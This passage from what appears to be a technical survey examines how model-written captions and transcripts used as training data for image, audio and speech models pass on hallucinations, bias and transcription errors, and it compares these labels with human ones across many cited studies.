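Longer captions are more likely to include an error because they contain more claims. In Apple's study, a short caption contains about 2.5 separate claims, a "descriptive" one 8.1 and a "dense" one 12.2. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, 88% of the short captions would contain no error, compared with 66% of the descriptive ones and 53% of the dense ones.

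For this reason, the share of error-free captions is a poor way to compare captioners that write at different lengths. CapsFusion is a collection of short captions that a language model made by merging web text with an older captioner's output. GPT-4o judged 72.3% of them error-free, compared with 73.9% of the captions that Tencent's captioner wrote for the same pictures. But the CapsFusion captions mentioned only 2.6 details each on average, and 14% of those details were false, while Tencent's mentioned 6.9, of which 5.4% were false.

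The best caption length also depends on the student model. Lai and colleagues trained CLIP, the image encoder used in LLaVA, on 300 million web pictures with different kinds of text. CLIP learns to match pictures with text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet and how often its first choice of caption for a COCO picture was correct.

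| Training text | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption found |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 65.7% | 54.2% |
| Short captions | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Descriptive captions | 27.3% | 52.3% |
| Captions that incorporate web text | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Short captions and web text | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Descriptive captions and web text | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| All three types of caption and web text | 64.9% | 70.1% |

Training CLIP on descriptive captions alone lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 38 points. Much of that loss seems to come from the mismatch between long training captions and short test phrases, because the encoder could still tell the categories apart. A simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output reached 75.7% accuracy after descriptive captions, compared with 78.3% after web text.

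Chatbots did best with dense captions, the longest type. Their average score after instruction training was 58.7, compared with 57.9 with short captions, 57.6 with web text and 56.3 with descriptive captions. The differences are small, and scores did not rise steadily with caption length. Lai and colleagues note that dense captions may also contain the most hallucinations, which these benchmarks would largely miss because most of their questions have short answers.

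### Using the original web text

Web text often describes its image badly, but it can contain facts that a captioner cannot get from the picture. In one of Tencent's examples, a drawing of a molecule came with text identifying it as oxalic acid. A captioner that reads the text can name the compound instead of only describing lines and letters. But it may also copy names that are wrong or unrelated to the picture, so Tencent's prompt allowed only names that the picture supported.

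Apple compared two ways of using this information. In one, the captioner merged the web text into its caption. In the other, the training data contained the web text and the model-written caption as separate descriptions. CLIP reached 66.2% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on descriptive captions and web text together, but only 39.0% when trained on merged captions alone. One likely reason is that the web text was more varied. In a sample of 17,500 pictures, it named more distinct things than any type of model-written caption. A single captioner tends to describe similar pictures in similar words, and merging the web text into its output removes much of the original wording.

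CLIP performed best when 40% to 50% of the text came from the web. Before instruction training, the best mixture for the chatbot was about one-third web text and two-thirds model-written captions. One chatbot trained only on model-written captions scored 15.5 on tasks without worked examples, compared with 37.0 for the best mixture. In another experiment, a chatbot trained only on descriptive captions scored 37.1, so removing web text does not always lower the score this much. After instruction training, adding web text to dense captions lowered the average score from 58.7 to 58.2.

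*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in video. Meta trained image and video encoders on billions of posts from Facebook and Instagram, using an internal model to write captions for the videos. Compared with users' own captions, the model's captions made the encoder better at retrieval (matching videos with text) but worse at classifying videos.

Mishra and colleagues suspected repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions. They had a small language model rewrite each caption "vividly" in fewer than thirty words. This removed the repetition but did not show that repetition had caused the loss. With short captions, Apple's encoder also got better at retrieval and worse at classification, and there the loss may have come from missing names and from the mismatch with short test phrases. A rewriter that works from text alone cannot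 restore an action or object that the captioner left out, and asking for vivid language may cause it to invent one.

### Details that the student cannot see

Suppose a large captioner can count the limousines in a car park and a small student cannot. Among photographs that look the same to the student, the captions correctly mention three limousines in 40% of cases, two in 35% and four in 25%. Training pushes the student to match these proportions, so its most probable answer for all of these photographs is "three", which is wrong 60% of the time. The student doesn't learn to write "several cars", which would always be right, because none of the captions were that vague.

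The captioner made no error here, so the student's mistake is not inherited. More captions of the same kind would not correct it. The student would have to get better at counting, for example by processing images at a higher resolution, or the captions would have to leave out the number.

An early trial suggested that the effect could be large. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used human corrections to reduce hallucination in a chatbot called Muffin, and the share of its answers in which people found errors fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. They then trained it on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. It mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, but the share of answers with an error rose to 75.3%, about where it had started. The share that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image rose from 21.9% to 45.2%.

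GPT-4V worked with images at 7.6 times the student's resolution, so its descriptions probably included details that the student could not make out. But an answer that mentions more objects is more likely to contain at least one error, even if each mention is as reliable as before. The test had only 146 questions and did not separate these two explanations.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more directly by removing details that a particular student could not see. A language model turned each detail in a caption into a question, such as how many limousines were under the track. The student answered each question several times. If more than 20% of its answers were wrong, the Gemini model edited the detail out of the caption, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". The student then trained on the edited captions.

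The table shows what human raters found in descriptions by three small student models trained on Gemini's captions. Each pair of figures gives the result with the original captions, then with the edited ones.

| Student | False statements | Reference details covered |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% |
| PaliGemma | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% |

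These percentages refer to individual statements, so a longer description does not automatically score worse. TinyLLaVA made far fewer false statements and covered as much as before. The other two improved less and left out more. The raters checked only 20 images per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

Captions written by people caused the same problem. With detailed human captions, 33.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's statements were false, more than with Gemini's captions. The human captions were longer, averaging 122 words against 92 for Gemini's. Editing the human captions reduced the share of false statements to 17.1%, but coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

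A control experiment weakens the case for the explanation based on unseen details. Yanuka and colleagues also trained the student on human captions with details removed at random. By an automatic count, 47.2% of the student's statements contradicted the reference after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random removal, and 33.7% after removal of the details it could not see. Random removal therefore produced most of the benefit. It also takes out some unseen details, so the result does not rule out the explanation, but targeting those details lowered the rate by only one more percentage point.

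Captions have to be edited separately for each student, because only about half of the details that the students failed to see were common to all three. The evidence of harm comes from students that trained on long captions late and then had to write long descriptions. Apple's chatbots benefited from dense captions, but this doesn't directly contradict that evidence, because they trained on the captions early, when a model may still learn to perceive new details, and Apple tested them mainly on short questions.

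Training against hallucination can also make captions less informative. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) compares several methods using a score that rewards captions for being both accurate and informative. Qwen2.5-VL often scored lower after training with methods that reward or penalise its own sampled answers, because it had learned to be cautious about everything. DPO and the paper's new method both improved the score in all three tests of generated text. A developer who checks only for false statements would miss the loss of detail.

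### Gender and cultural bias

Bias in captions can pass to student models like any other regular pattern. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared short human captions of COCO pictures with three kinds of longer, model-written ones. They measured how often captions gave a person the wrong gender and how unevenly captions mentioned objects in pictures of men and of women. If captions mention 60% of the handbags in pictures of men and 40% in pictures of women, the gap for handbags is 20 points, and the unevenness score is the average gap over all objects. They then trained BLIP, an older captioner, separately on each set of captions and measured its output.

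| Training captions | Wrong gender: captions → student | Object gap: captions → student | Captions with a false object: captions → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0% → 3.1% | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0% → 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 1.4% → 4.2% | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5% → 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 3.2% → 4.8% | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2% → 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5% → 3.4% | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7% → 21.5% |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that students amplify the bias in their training captions by 30.9% on average. But the student trained on human captions gave 3.1% of people the wrong gender when its captions had no such errors, so part of the increase comes from the student itself, and comparing students with one another is more informative. The student trained on ShareGPT4V, whose GPT-4V captions have recurring errors, identified gender almost as well as the student trained on human captions. Its object gap was almost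 four times as large, though, and it mentioned objects that weren't there more than four times as often. The student therefore clearly inherited uneven attention to objects from these captions, but inherited gender errors much less.

A third measure of gender bias tests how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the caption, compared with human captions. The score rose from the training captions to the student for FuseCap and CapsFusion, but fell from 17.4 to 14.3 for ShareGPT4V. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) points out that this measure cannot identify where an increase in bias comes from, and that it depends heavily on the model that converts captions into numbers.

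The evidence on cultural bias is less direct. When captions by native speakers are scarce, developers often machine-translate English ones. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) argues that speakers of different languages tend to notice and describe different things, and that translated captions keep the English speaker's choice of what to mention. New captions guided by examples from native speakers improved a multilingual version of CLIP in German and Japanese. This suggests that the student inherits the choice of what to describe as well as the vocabulary.

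Going back to web text would not remove the problem. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used captions of everyday things such as houses and roads to estimate which countries large image datasets show, and found large disparities between countries. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that an image generator kept producing Western faces and streets, even for requests in Chinese and after training meant to correct this. Its developers blame the original training data as a whole, so the case does not show how much captions contributed.

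### Captions that people speak aloud

Human captions avoid the errors of an image model, but long ones are hard to collect. People who type them tend to mention only the most obvious things, and some may paste in a chatbot's answer. For *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI therefore asked people to describe pictures aloud for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90, guided by seven questions. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model without access to the pictures tidied the text. The recordings are also evidence that a person made the description. The resulting dataset, PixMo-Cap, has 712,000 pictures with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

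The main drawback is how much of people's time this takes. PixMo-Cap draws on 1.3 million transcripts. Even at 60 seconds each, the talking alone would take more than 21,000 hours, or almost 11 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

To measure the benefit of human captions, Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the same pictures and trained a second version of their 7B model, Molmo, on the result. The version trained on human captions described pictures slightly better, scoring 54.1 against 52.9 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. The version trained on GPT-4o's captions averaged slightly higher across 11 benchmarks, 77.5 against 76.9, and people preferred its answers in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties.

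Human captions thus brought no clear gain in overall quality. Their advantage is that no image model's systematic errors can enter the labels, though the comparison does not show whether the student makes fewer such errors. The choice of pictures seems to matter more than who describes them. The description score was only 36.3 when the researchers used 158,000 pictures with captions from the ShareGPT4V project and a GPT-4o version of it, compared with 51.6 when they used 178,000 pictures from PixMo-Cap.

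*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. People described 431,000 short clips aloud and then summarised the 104,000 videos the clips came from. Whisper-1 transcribed the speech and a language model rewrote it. To add small details, the team also had Molmo caption individual frames, and a language model merged those captions with the human descriptions. The final captions average 924 words per video, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video-178K, an earlier set that relies on GPT.

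Adding Molmo's captions gives up some of the independence that made the recordings valuable. If Molmo hallucinates an object in a frame, the object can end up in a caption that the dataset lists as human, and Molmo2 can learn it. A captioner trained on these captions also described more videos, and a language model used those descriptions to write a million questions and answers. The hallucinated object could spread to those too. Tracing it would require the spoken transcripts from before the merge.

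## Writing captions for sound and music

Human-written captions are scarcer for sound than for pictures. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) reports about 46,000 clips in AudioCaps and 7,000 in Clotho, the two standard collections for short recordings, compared with 330,000 image-caption pairs in COCO. Sound is also more ambiguous, since a low rumble may come from a lorry, an aircraft or distant thunder. Developers use several methods to generate captions with models, and each tends to produce a different error.

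| Route | Examples | What the model works from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting metadata | WavCaps | Tags and uploaders' descriptions | Details that nobody can hear, and missing sounds |
| Adding visual clues | Auto-ACD, Sound-VECaps | Sound tags and video frames | Details that are visible but not audible |
| Captioning the recording | AudioSetCaps, LAION-BVD | The recording | Sounds that aren't there, often music |
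| Writing questions | AVQA-GPT | Captions | Questions about absent sounds, or with answers that anyone could guess |

### Rewriting tags and descriptions

For WavCaps, a collection of 403,000 clips, ChatGPT turned existing tags and uploaders' descriptions into short captions without receiving the audio. Suppose an uploader describes a recording as "church bell, Lisbon, new microphone". The language model has to infer that the city and the microphone are inaudible and leave them out. It can't add background traffic that the uploader didn't mention. A student model trained on many such captions may learn to leave out background sounds.

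Text that lists only the sounds in a clip can also teach a student to agree that any sound is present. Kuan and Lee (2025) measured this in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B to write descriptions from the tags and human captions of 316 hours of audio. Their student connected Whisper's encoder to the same LLaMA model through a small adapter, and they trained only the adapter. They then asked the student yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clip contained a car horn. In one version of the training data, half the descriptions listed sounds as absent, while the total number of examples stayed the same.

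| Training labels | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, present sounds only | 66.3% | 74.8% |
| LLaMA, present and absent sounds | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, present sounds only | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, present and absent sounds | 52.6% | 80.0% |

The tendency to answer "yes" comes from what the descriptions leave out. It can develop even if every description is correct, so it is not an inherited error.

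Gemini was the stronger labeller, but students trained on its labels performed worse. Kuan and Lee conclude that having the student's own language model write the labels helps. One likely reason is that the labels then use wording the model would produce anyway, so the adapter only has to learn about sound. Using a labeller closely related to the student can therefore help training, even though it makes shared errors harder to detect.

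Labels for absent sounds can also be wrong. For a clip with the caption "A woman talks nearby as water pours", LLaMA listed birdsong as absent based only on the caption, which doesn't mention birds. If birds are singing quietly in the background, the label trains the student to ignore them.

### Adding clues from the video

Many sound clips come from videos, and the picture can show what made a noise. Captions in Auto-ACD (1.5 million clips) and Sound-VECaps (1.7 million) combine information about the sound with visual clues. But these captions may mention visual details, such as a red car or a small dog. A student model that receives only the sound learns to guess these details, as image models can when captions mention details they cannot detect in the image.

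Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvA*, tried to use video to improve audio captions while keeping visual details out of them. They started from AudioSet-Strong, a dataset in which people marked when each sound starts and stops. Gemini-2.5-Pro turned these marks into captions that follow the order of events. Whisper transcribed the speech, OpenMu described the music, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B described the video frames. A language model, QwQ-32B, then merged everything into about 54,000 captions averaging 68 words.

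The prompt for the merge told the language model to rank the human marks above all other sources and to use the video only to resolve ambiguous sounds. For example, the model could change a "generic rumble" to an aeroplane if the frames clearly showed one. It had to leave out all other visual information.

To check the result, Xie and colleagues had another language model look through a random sample of 500 captions for any that seemed to need visual evidence. It flagged seven, or 1.4%, for phrases such as "small dog" and "vintage-style telephone bell". At that rate, about 750 of the 54,000 captions would contain such a phrase. The team left these captions in the training data.

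The auditing model received only the caption, so it could judge whether a phrase sounded visual but not whether the recording supported it. If a caption says that an aeroplane passes overhead, the auditor would probably accept it, because its instructions allowed any source that a listener could plausibly identify. But the recording may contain only a rumble, and the detail about the aeroplane may have come from the video. The audit is therefore likely to miss the corrections that the prompt allowed. It can also wrongly flag phrases such as "indoor environment", which a listener could infer from an echo. A better test would ask people to name the sources in a clip without seeing the video.

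### Captioning the recording

An audio-language model, which takes sound as input and writes text, avoids both problems because it works directly from the recording, but it can still describe things that aren't in it.

For LAION-BVD, a dataset of web videos, Hochlehnert and colleagues used scene changes to split 2.4 million videos into 55 million clips. They picked 10 million of these at random, each between 2 and 30 seconds long, and had the model Audio Flamingo 3 caption them with the prompt "Describe the audio sounds in 10 words or less." They chose the 10-word limit because captions in the AudioCaps and Clotho datasets average about 8 and 11 words. This produced 27,500 hours of captioned audio. People who checked a small sample judged 79% of the captions accurate.

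The team used the captions to train CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that matches recordings with text. Depending on the model's size, its average score on five measures was between 42.9 and 46.8, compared with 42.1 to 45.0 when it was trained on LAION-Audio, an older collection of about 634,000 clips. Adding the curated AudioSet collection to LAION-Audio raised the range to 55.5–56.6, a much larger gain than the millions of new captions produced. AudioCaps, one of the test sets, takes its recordings from AudioSet, which probably explains part of that gain.

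### Had the captioner heard the test?

A captioner trained on a benchmark's recordings may describe them in a way that gives models trained on its captions an advantage on that benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3's training data included 356 of the 975 recordings in the AudioCaps test, though with different captions from the ones the test uses.

The team tested their CLAP models again on 607 recordings that Audio Flamingo 3 had not trained on. In this test, a model must find the right caption for a recording, or the right recording for a caption, and it succeeds if the match is among its first five choices. Fewer candidates make this easier, and cutting the set from 963 recordings to 607 raised scores by about 8.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those on a random set of 607 recordings. A negative number in the table means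 that a model did worse on the recordings new to Audio Flamingo 3 than on the random set.

| Training data | Finding the caption | Finding the recording |
|---|---|---|
| All mixtures with LAION-BVD captions | −1.20 | −3.49 |
| All mixtures without them | −2.56 | −3.09 |
| LAION-BVD only, 10 million clips | −0.81 | −2.52 |
| LAION-BVD only, 1.7 million clips | −0.39 | −4.50 |
| LAION-Audio only | +0.97 | −1.48 |

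Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the overlap does not explain their models' scores, because models trained with LAION-BVD captions lost less than the others, but this is true only for finding the caption. The comparison group also includes models trained directly on AudioCaps or AudioSet data, which lost the most on that task. LAION-Audio alone is a fairer comparison, and the two models trained only on LAION-BVD lost between 1.0 and 3.0 points more than it did. This difference may be chance, but the captioner's earlier exposure could also have given them a small advantage.

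Another result supports the team's conclusion. Audio Flamingo 3 had also trained on recordings from Clotho's training set, with access to their captions. If it had passed on the style of those captions, its students should have done well on Clotho, but they did worse than the models trained on LAION-Audio.

A student's own training data can overlap with a test too. Xie and colleagues compared 1,000 questions from MMAU, a widely used multiple-choice test on sound, music and speech, with the AudioSet recordings in their training data. They removed 149 questions whose recordings were probably duplicates. All seven models they tested then scored lower on the perception questions, by 0.75 to 3.7 points. They did not compare this with removing questions at random, so the scores may have fallen only because the removed questions were easier.

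### Why music is a weak point

Music seems to be the hardest type of audio for audio-language models to describe reliably. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models with 12,000 questions designed to make them hallucinate. Half were about the recording, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half were about outside facts and often included a false claim.

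All ten models hallucinated most on music and least on speech. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsupported answers to 47.6% of questions about music, 33.0% about other sounds and 27.7% about speech. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two best models overall, gave unsupported answers to 36.5% of all questions.

These rates don't measure errors in captions, because a captioning prompt doesn't normally suggest a sound that is absent. One of the two music sources also consists of strokes on the mridangam, a South Indian drum, and these may be harder than ordinary songs. The ranking is still a reason to check music labels with particular care.

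### Questions about music that isn't there

When a language model writes questions from captions, errors about music in the captions can spread to the questions. For *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT captions from AudioSetCaps written by Qwen2-Audio, with separate captions for the sounds, speech and music in each clip. ChatGPT wrote a question for each clip with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The team reviewed the output and found the quality reasonable, but noticed that the captions contained hallucinations, especially of music that wasn't in the recording. ChatGPT had no access to the sound, so it could write questions about that music.

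Qwen2.5-Omni-7B nevertheless did better when trained on these questions than when trained on human ones. In the table, AVQA contains questions that people wrote for 40,000 clips, and AVQA-GPT contains ChatGPT's questions for the same clips. VGGS-GPT applies the method to a larger collection, from which the team used 54,000 examples. MMAR is a second multiple-choice test.

| Training questions | MMAU average | MMAU music | MMAR average |
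|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| AVQA (human) | 68.6% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| AVQA-GPT | 69.9% | 73.1% | 61.5% |
| VGGS-GPT | 71.3% | 74.3% | 63.4% |

The music score rose most with the questions from ChatGPT, even though the captions were least reliable for music. This result has several possible explanations.

The training method rewards a choice between given answers. Rouditchenko and colleagues had the student answer each question four times. An answer earned a reward r of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

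(r − mean of the four rewards) / standard deviation of the four rewards

If two of the four answers match the label, they get +1 and the other two get −1. Suppose a clip contains only the sound of a vacuum cleaner, but the caption mentions electronic music and ChatGPT writes a question about the genre. Training then pushes the student towards answering "electronic". The question already mentions music, so the student isn't directly rewarded for claiming there is any. It may still learn to associate vacuum cleaner noise with electronic music, but a multiple-choice test about real music won't detect this error.

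Much of the benefit may also have little to do with sound. Without any audio, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 49.3% of the MMAU questions correctly before training and 51.7% after training on the human AVQA questions. That gain of 2.4 points is close to the 2.7 points it gained when tested with audio. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of written science questions, raised the score with audio to 68.2%, compared with 68.6% after training on AVQA. If training on written questions can help this much, a false statement about a recording need not do much harm.

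This explanation has limits. The student's score fell slightly, to 65.6%, when the team trained it on the AVQA questions without their audio. The older Qwen2-Audio's score rose from 52.7% to 58.8% after training without audio and to 63.2% after training with it, so the recordings contributed. The team also reports these comparisons only for the human questions and ARC-Easy, not for the questions ChatGPT wrote.

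The team does not say how many of ChatGPT's questions asked about absent music, so most of the questions may have been correct. The team also did not measure whether the student became more likely to report music that isn't there. The direct test would be to ask the trained student to describe clips without music and compare its answers with those of the untrained model. A good score on MMAU can't replace that test, because existing tests consist mainly of questions that have an answer, as Kuan and Lee (2026) point out in *AQUA-Bench*. Their test adds questions that don't fit the recording or lack a correct option, and models that did well on ordinary questions often struggled with these.

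### Questions that need no recording

If a student can answer a question from its wording, as the result without audio suggests, the question neither teaches nor tests perception. The prompt for AVQA-GPT required ChatGPT to write questions "answerable only by listening", but ChatGPT couldn't verify this without the recording. Xie and colleagues also had a language model write questions from captions, and required it to quote the words in the caption that justify each answer. This ensures that the answer agrees with the caption, but the caption may still be wrong about the sound.

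Several studies have measured how many test questions have this flaw. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) gave language models only the questions and options. The models scored between the high 20s and low 40s, in per cent, on MMAU and two similar tests, and 16% to 30% on the paper's own test, which has more convincing wrong answers and up to ten options. Part of the drop comes from the extra options, which lower the score from pure guessing.

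The order of the options can also help reveal the answer. Xie and colleagues found that the first option was correct for 39.5% of the original MMAU questions and the last for only 12.6%. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. They shuffled the options for their own tests. If the Omni-R1 experiments used the original order, part of the 49.3% scored without audio could come from a preference for early options.

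A model's score without audio depends partly on how willing it is to guess, so a low score doesn't prove that a test requires listening. In *ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of spoken Spanish, one text-only model scored 41.0%, against 23.05% for random guessing. Two others scored lower, but they declined to answer many questions, and each refusal counted as wrong. The larger model scored 23.8% and declined 53% of the questions, while the smaller scored 19.5% and declined 32%. Both were right more often than chance on the questions they answered.

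A higher score with audio also doesn't show that a model uses the whole recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) compared results with full, partial and no audio. Models did better with sound, but short fragments of the recording provided much of the gain. A question about a single bark, for example, doesn't test whether a model can follow a sequence of events.

One remedy is to discard questions that a text-only model can answer. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes an audio contest whose organisers did this and then had people check the rest, which left 3,000 questions. The organisers selected the training questions in a similar way. This filter removes questions that are too easy to guess, but it can keep a question about music that isn't in the recording, because a text-only model may well fail to guess an answer that comes only from a false caption.

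### Wrong words in long captions

Some captions cover speech, music and background sounds together, so they can pass on transcription errors as well. For *Bagpiper*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Captioner to write 422 million such captions. They filtered these and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter student, also called Bagpiper, to generate captions from sound and sound from captions.

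The captioner transcribed the speech completely correctly in only about 60% of its captions for LibriSpeech, a standard test of read English. When another model extracted the spoken words from the captions, the word error rate was 5.5% for the captioner and 5.0% for the student before fine-tuning. These similar rates are consistent with the student inheriting the captioner's errors, but they don't show that the two models got the same words wrong.

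The student's rate fell to 2.5% after fine-tuning, in which it learned to understand recordings using captions written by Gemini models. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to better supervision. The fine-tuning data also included recordings from LibriSpeech's training set, so the new captions may not explain all of the improvement.

Bagpiper writes a caption before it answers a question, so the team could test whether wrong words in the caption lead to wrong answers. A speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, transcribed the recordings for 333 speech questions from MMAU. A language model then corrected Bagpiper's captions to match the transcripts, and Bagpiper answered from the corrected captions. Accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.0%, or two more correct answers.

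Wrong words therefore seem to matter little for these questions, many of which may not depend on exact wording. The correction may also have missed errors. The recogniser and the correcting model both belong to the Qwen family, as do Bagpiper's language model and audio encoder, and related models may get the same words wrong.

The test also concerns captions the student wrote while answering, so it does not show how wrong transcripts in the training captions affected the student. To measure that effect, the team would have to train one student on the original captions and another on corrected ones.

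### Emotion and speaking style

Captions increasingly describe how people speak as well as what they say. The captions used to write Omni-R1's questions could include a speaker's emotion, gender and language. One example caption for Bagpiper describes a singer's voice as strained, aggressive and raspy, with an accent that could be British or Australian. Tian and colleagues then had language models write questions and answers from such captions, using a list of 108 topics that includes sarcasm, fake emotion and a speaker's likely occupation. They acknowledge that no experts verified this list or the training examples.

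These labels can be wrong when a model infers emotion from the words. A transcript that reads "Great, thanks a lot" looks friendly, but the speaker may be furious. The prompt for EvA's captions allowed the language model to use the transcript to judge emotional tone, but restricted mentions of emotion to cases where the audio strongly supported them. The language model had no access to the audio, so it depended on the other models' descriptions. If it regularly labels polite words as cheerful, a student model can learn to do the same and rely less on the voice.

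Comparing captions with existing human labels could reveal this error, which correcting transcripts, as in the Bagpiper test, would miss because every word may already be right. Bagpiper's fine-tuning data includes almost 18,000 recordings from IEMOCAP and MELD, two collections that people have labelled for emotion, and Gemini wrote new captions for these recordings. The comparison would show how often the captions and the human labels disagree, and whether they disagree most when the words and the tone of voice conflict.

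## Transcribing speech with another recogniser

The correct transcript of a speech recording is nearly fixed, so researchers can directly compare model-written transcripts with human ones by training the same student model on each. Transcripts from a good recogniser are sometimes the better training data. Their main weakness is audio without speech, for which Whisper usually outputs text anyway.

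### The Distil-Whisper recipe

Gandhi and colleagues made Distil-Whisper in four steps:

1. **Segment.** Whisper takes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time. Most public speech datasets already consist of shorter clips, each with its own transcript.
2. **Transcribe.** Whisper large-v2 transcribed every clip, taking the most probable word fragment at each step. A slower search over several candidate transcripts made little difference to the student.
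3. **Discard.** Software put Whisper's transcript and the dataset's own into the same format and calculated the word error rate between them. If it was above 10%, the clip was out.
4. **Train a smaller decoder.** The student has 2 decoder layers instead of 32. Training made eight passes through the data and minimised 0.8 × KL + CE. CE is the cross-entropy on Whisper's words, and KL is the divergence between the student's and Whisper's probabilities for each next fragment.

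The student had an average word error rate of 10.1% on four test sets from outside the training data, compared with 9.1% for large-v2, and ran 5.8 times as fast.

To choose the threshold in step 3, the team trained students briefly with different limits:

| Highest word error rate allowed | Data discarded | Student's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
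| 10% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 11.4% |

Removing the worst 6.2% of the data accounted for 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained. Stricter limits discard far more data for less benefit and leave only the easy clips. Losing data probably did little harm here, because extra data helped less and less. Going from about 14,000 hours to the full set lowered the student's error rate only from 11.6% to 11.4%.

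The filter needs an existing transcript for every clip, so Distil-Whisper depends on earlier transcripts even though it never trains on their words. The filter also can't identify which of the two transcripts is wrong, so if the dataset's transcript is bad, it discards a clip that Whisper may have transcribed perfectly.

### When a model's transcripts beat human ones

In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022), Hwang, Sim and colleagues at Google trained the same small recogniser on about 575,000 hours of English, once with the original labels and once with labels from a larger model. With the larger model's labels, the word error rate was 5.1% instead of 5.9% on voice searches, and 2.6% instead of 3.2% on longer utterances.

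The labeller had about four times as many parameters as the student. It could also use the audio after a word, while the student had to transcribe with less than a second's delay. Hwang and colleagues also say its labels were more consistent than human ones. This fits the earlier point that a model trained on many transcribers' work can average out their individual mistakes.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. About 440,000 of the 575,000 hours came from YouTube, and Google derived their labels from video transcripts using a confidence filter, so less than a quarter of the "human" data was transcribed by hand. An extra training step also lowered the first student's error rate to 5.5%, which halves the gap. The labeller had also been trained on the human labels.

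A newer comparison favours human transcripts. In *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper*, Thorbecke, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2024) trained small student recognisers from scratch on Common Voice, a collection of read sentences. The table gives the students' word error rates when they could process a whole recording at once.

| Labels | Catalan | English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
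|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 41.1% | 21.5% | 25.7% | 33.8% | 20.1% | 32.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 12.8% | 16.2% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Human | 4.9% | 14.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 10.2% |

Human labels gave better results in all six languages, narrowly in Spanish and by a wide margin in Catalan. The human labels in this dataset are unusually good because volunteers read prepared sentences aloud, and the label is the sentence they were given. Google's labeller had the advantage of being trained on the same kinds of recording it labelled, whereas OpenAI says it did not train Whisper on Common Voice. The value of model-written labels thus depends on how good the human labels are and how closely the labeller's training data matches the recordings.

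A small amount of human-labelled speech can partly make up for a poor labeller. Adding 100 hours of it to Whisper tiny's labels cut the Italian error rate from 32.2% to 19.8%. Adding the same 100 hours to large-v3's labels raised the error rate slightly, to 11.6%.

Students can also outperform Whisper itself. Zolkepli cites figures that put Canary-1B-v2's average word error rate at 8.1% on its 25 languages, compared with 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. Human labels, which make up 13% of Canary's training data, probably contributed. Sekoyan and colleagues also ended the training with a cleaner, better balanced selection of the data, which cut the error rate on FLEURS, a multilingual test of read speech, from 11.0% to 8.4%.

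Combining several labellers is another option. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) merges transcripts from three recognisers and corrects the result with an audio-language model. Student models trained on the merged transcripts performed nearly as well as those trained on human transcripts, and better than those trained on the other model-written labels in the study.

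Whisper gains less from training on its own transcripts than on editors' subtitles. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) compares the two for the same speech. The subtitles reword what people say. Whisper's transcripts were closer to the dialect, but training on them brought no measurable improvement. It reinforced patterns already present in Whisper's output, such as a tendency to use one past tense and broadcasters' vocabulary.

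### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

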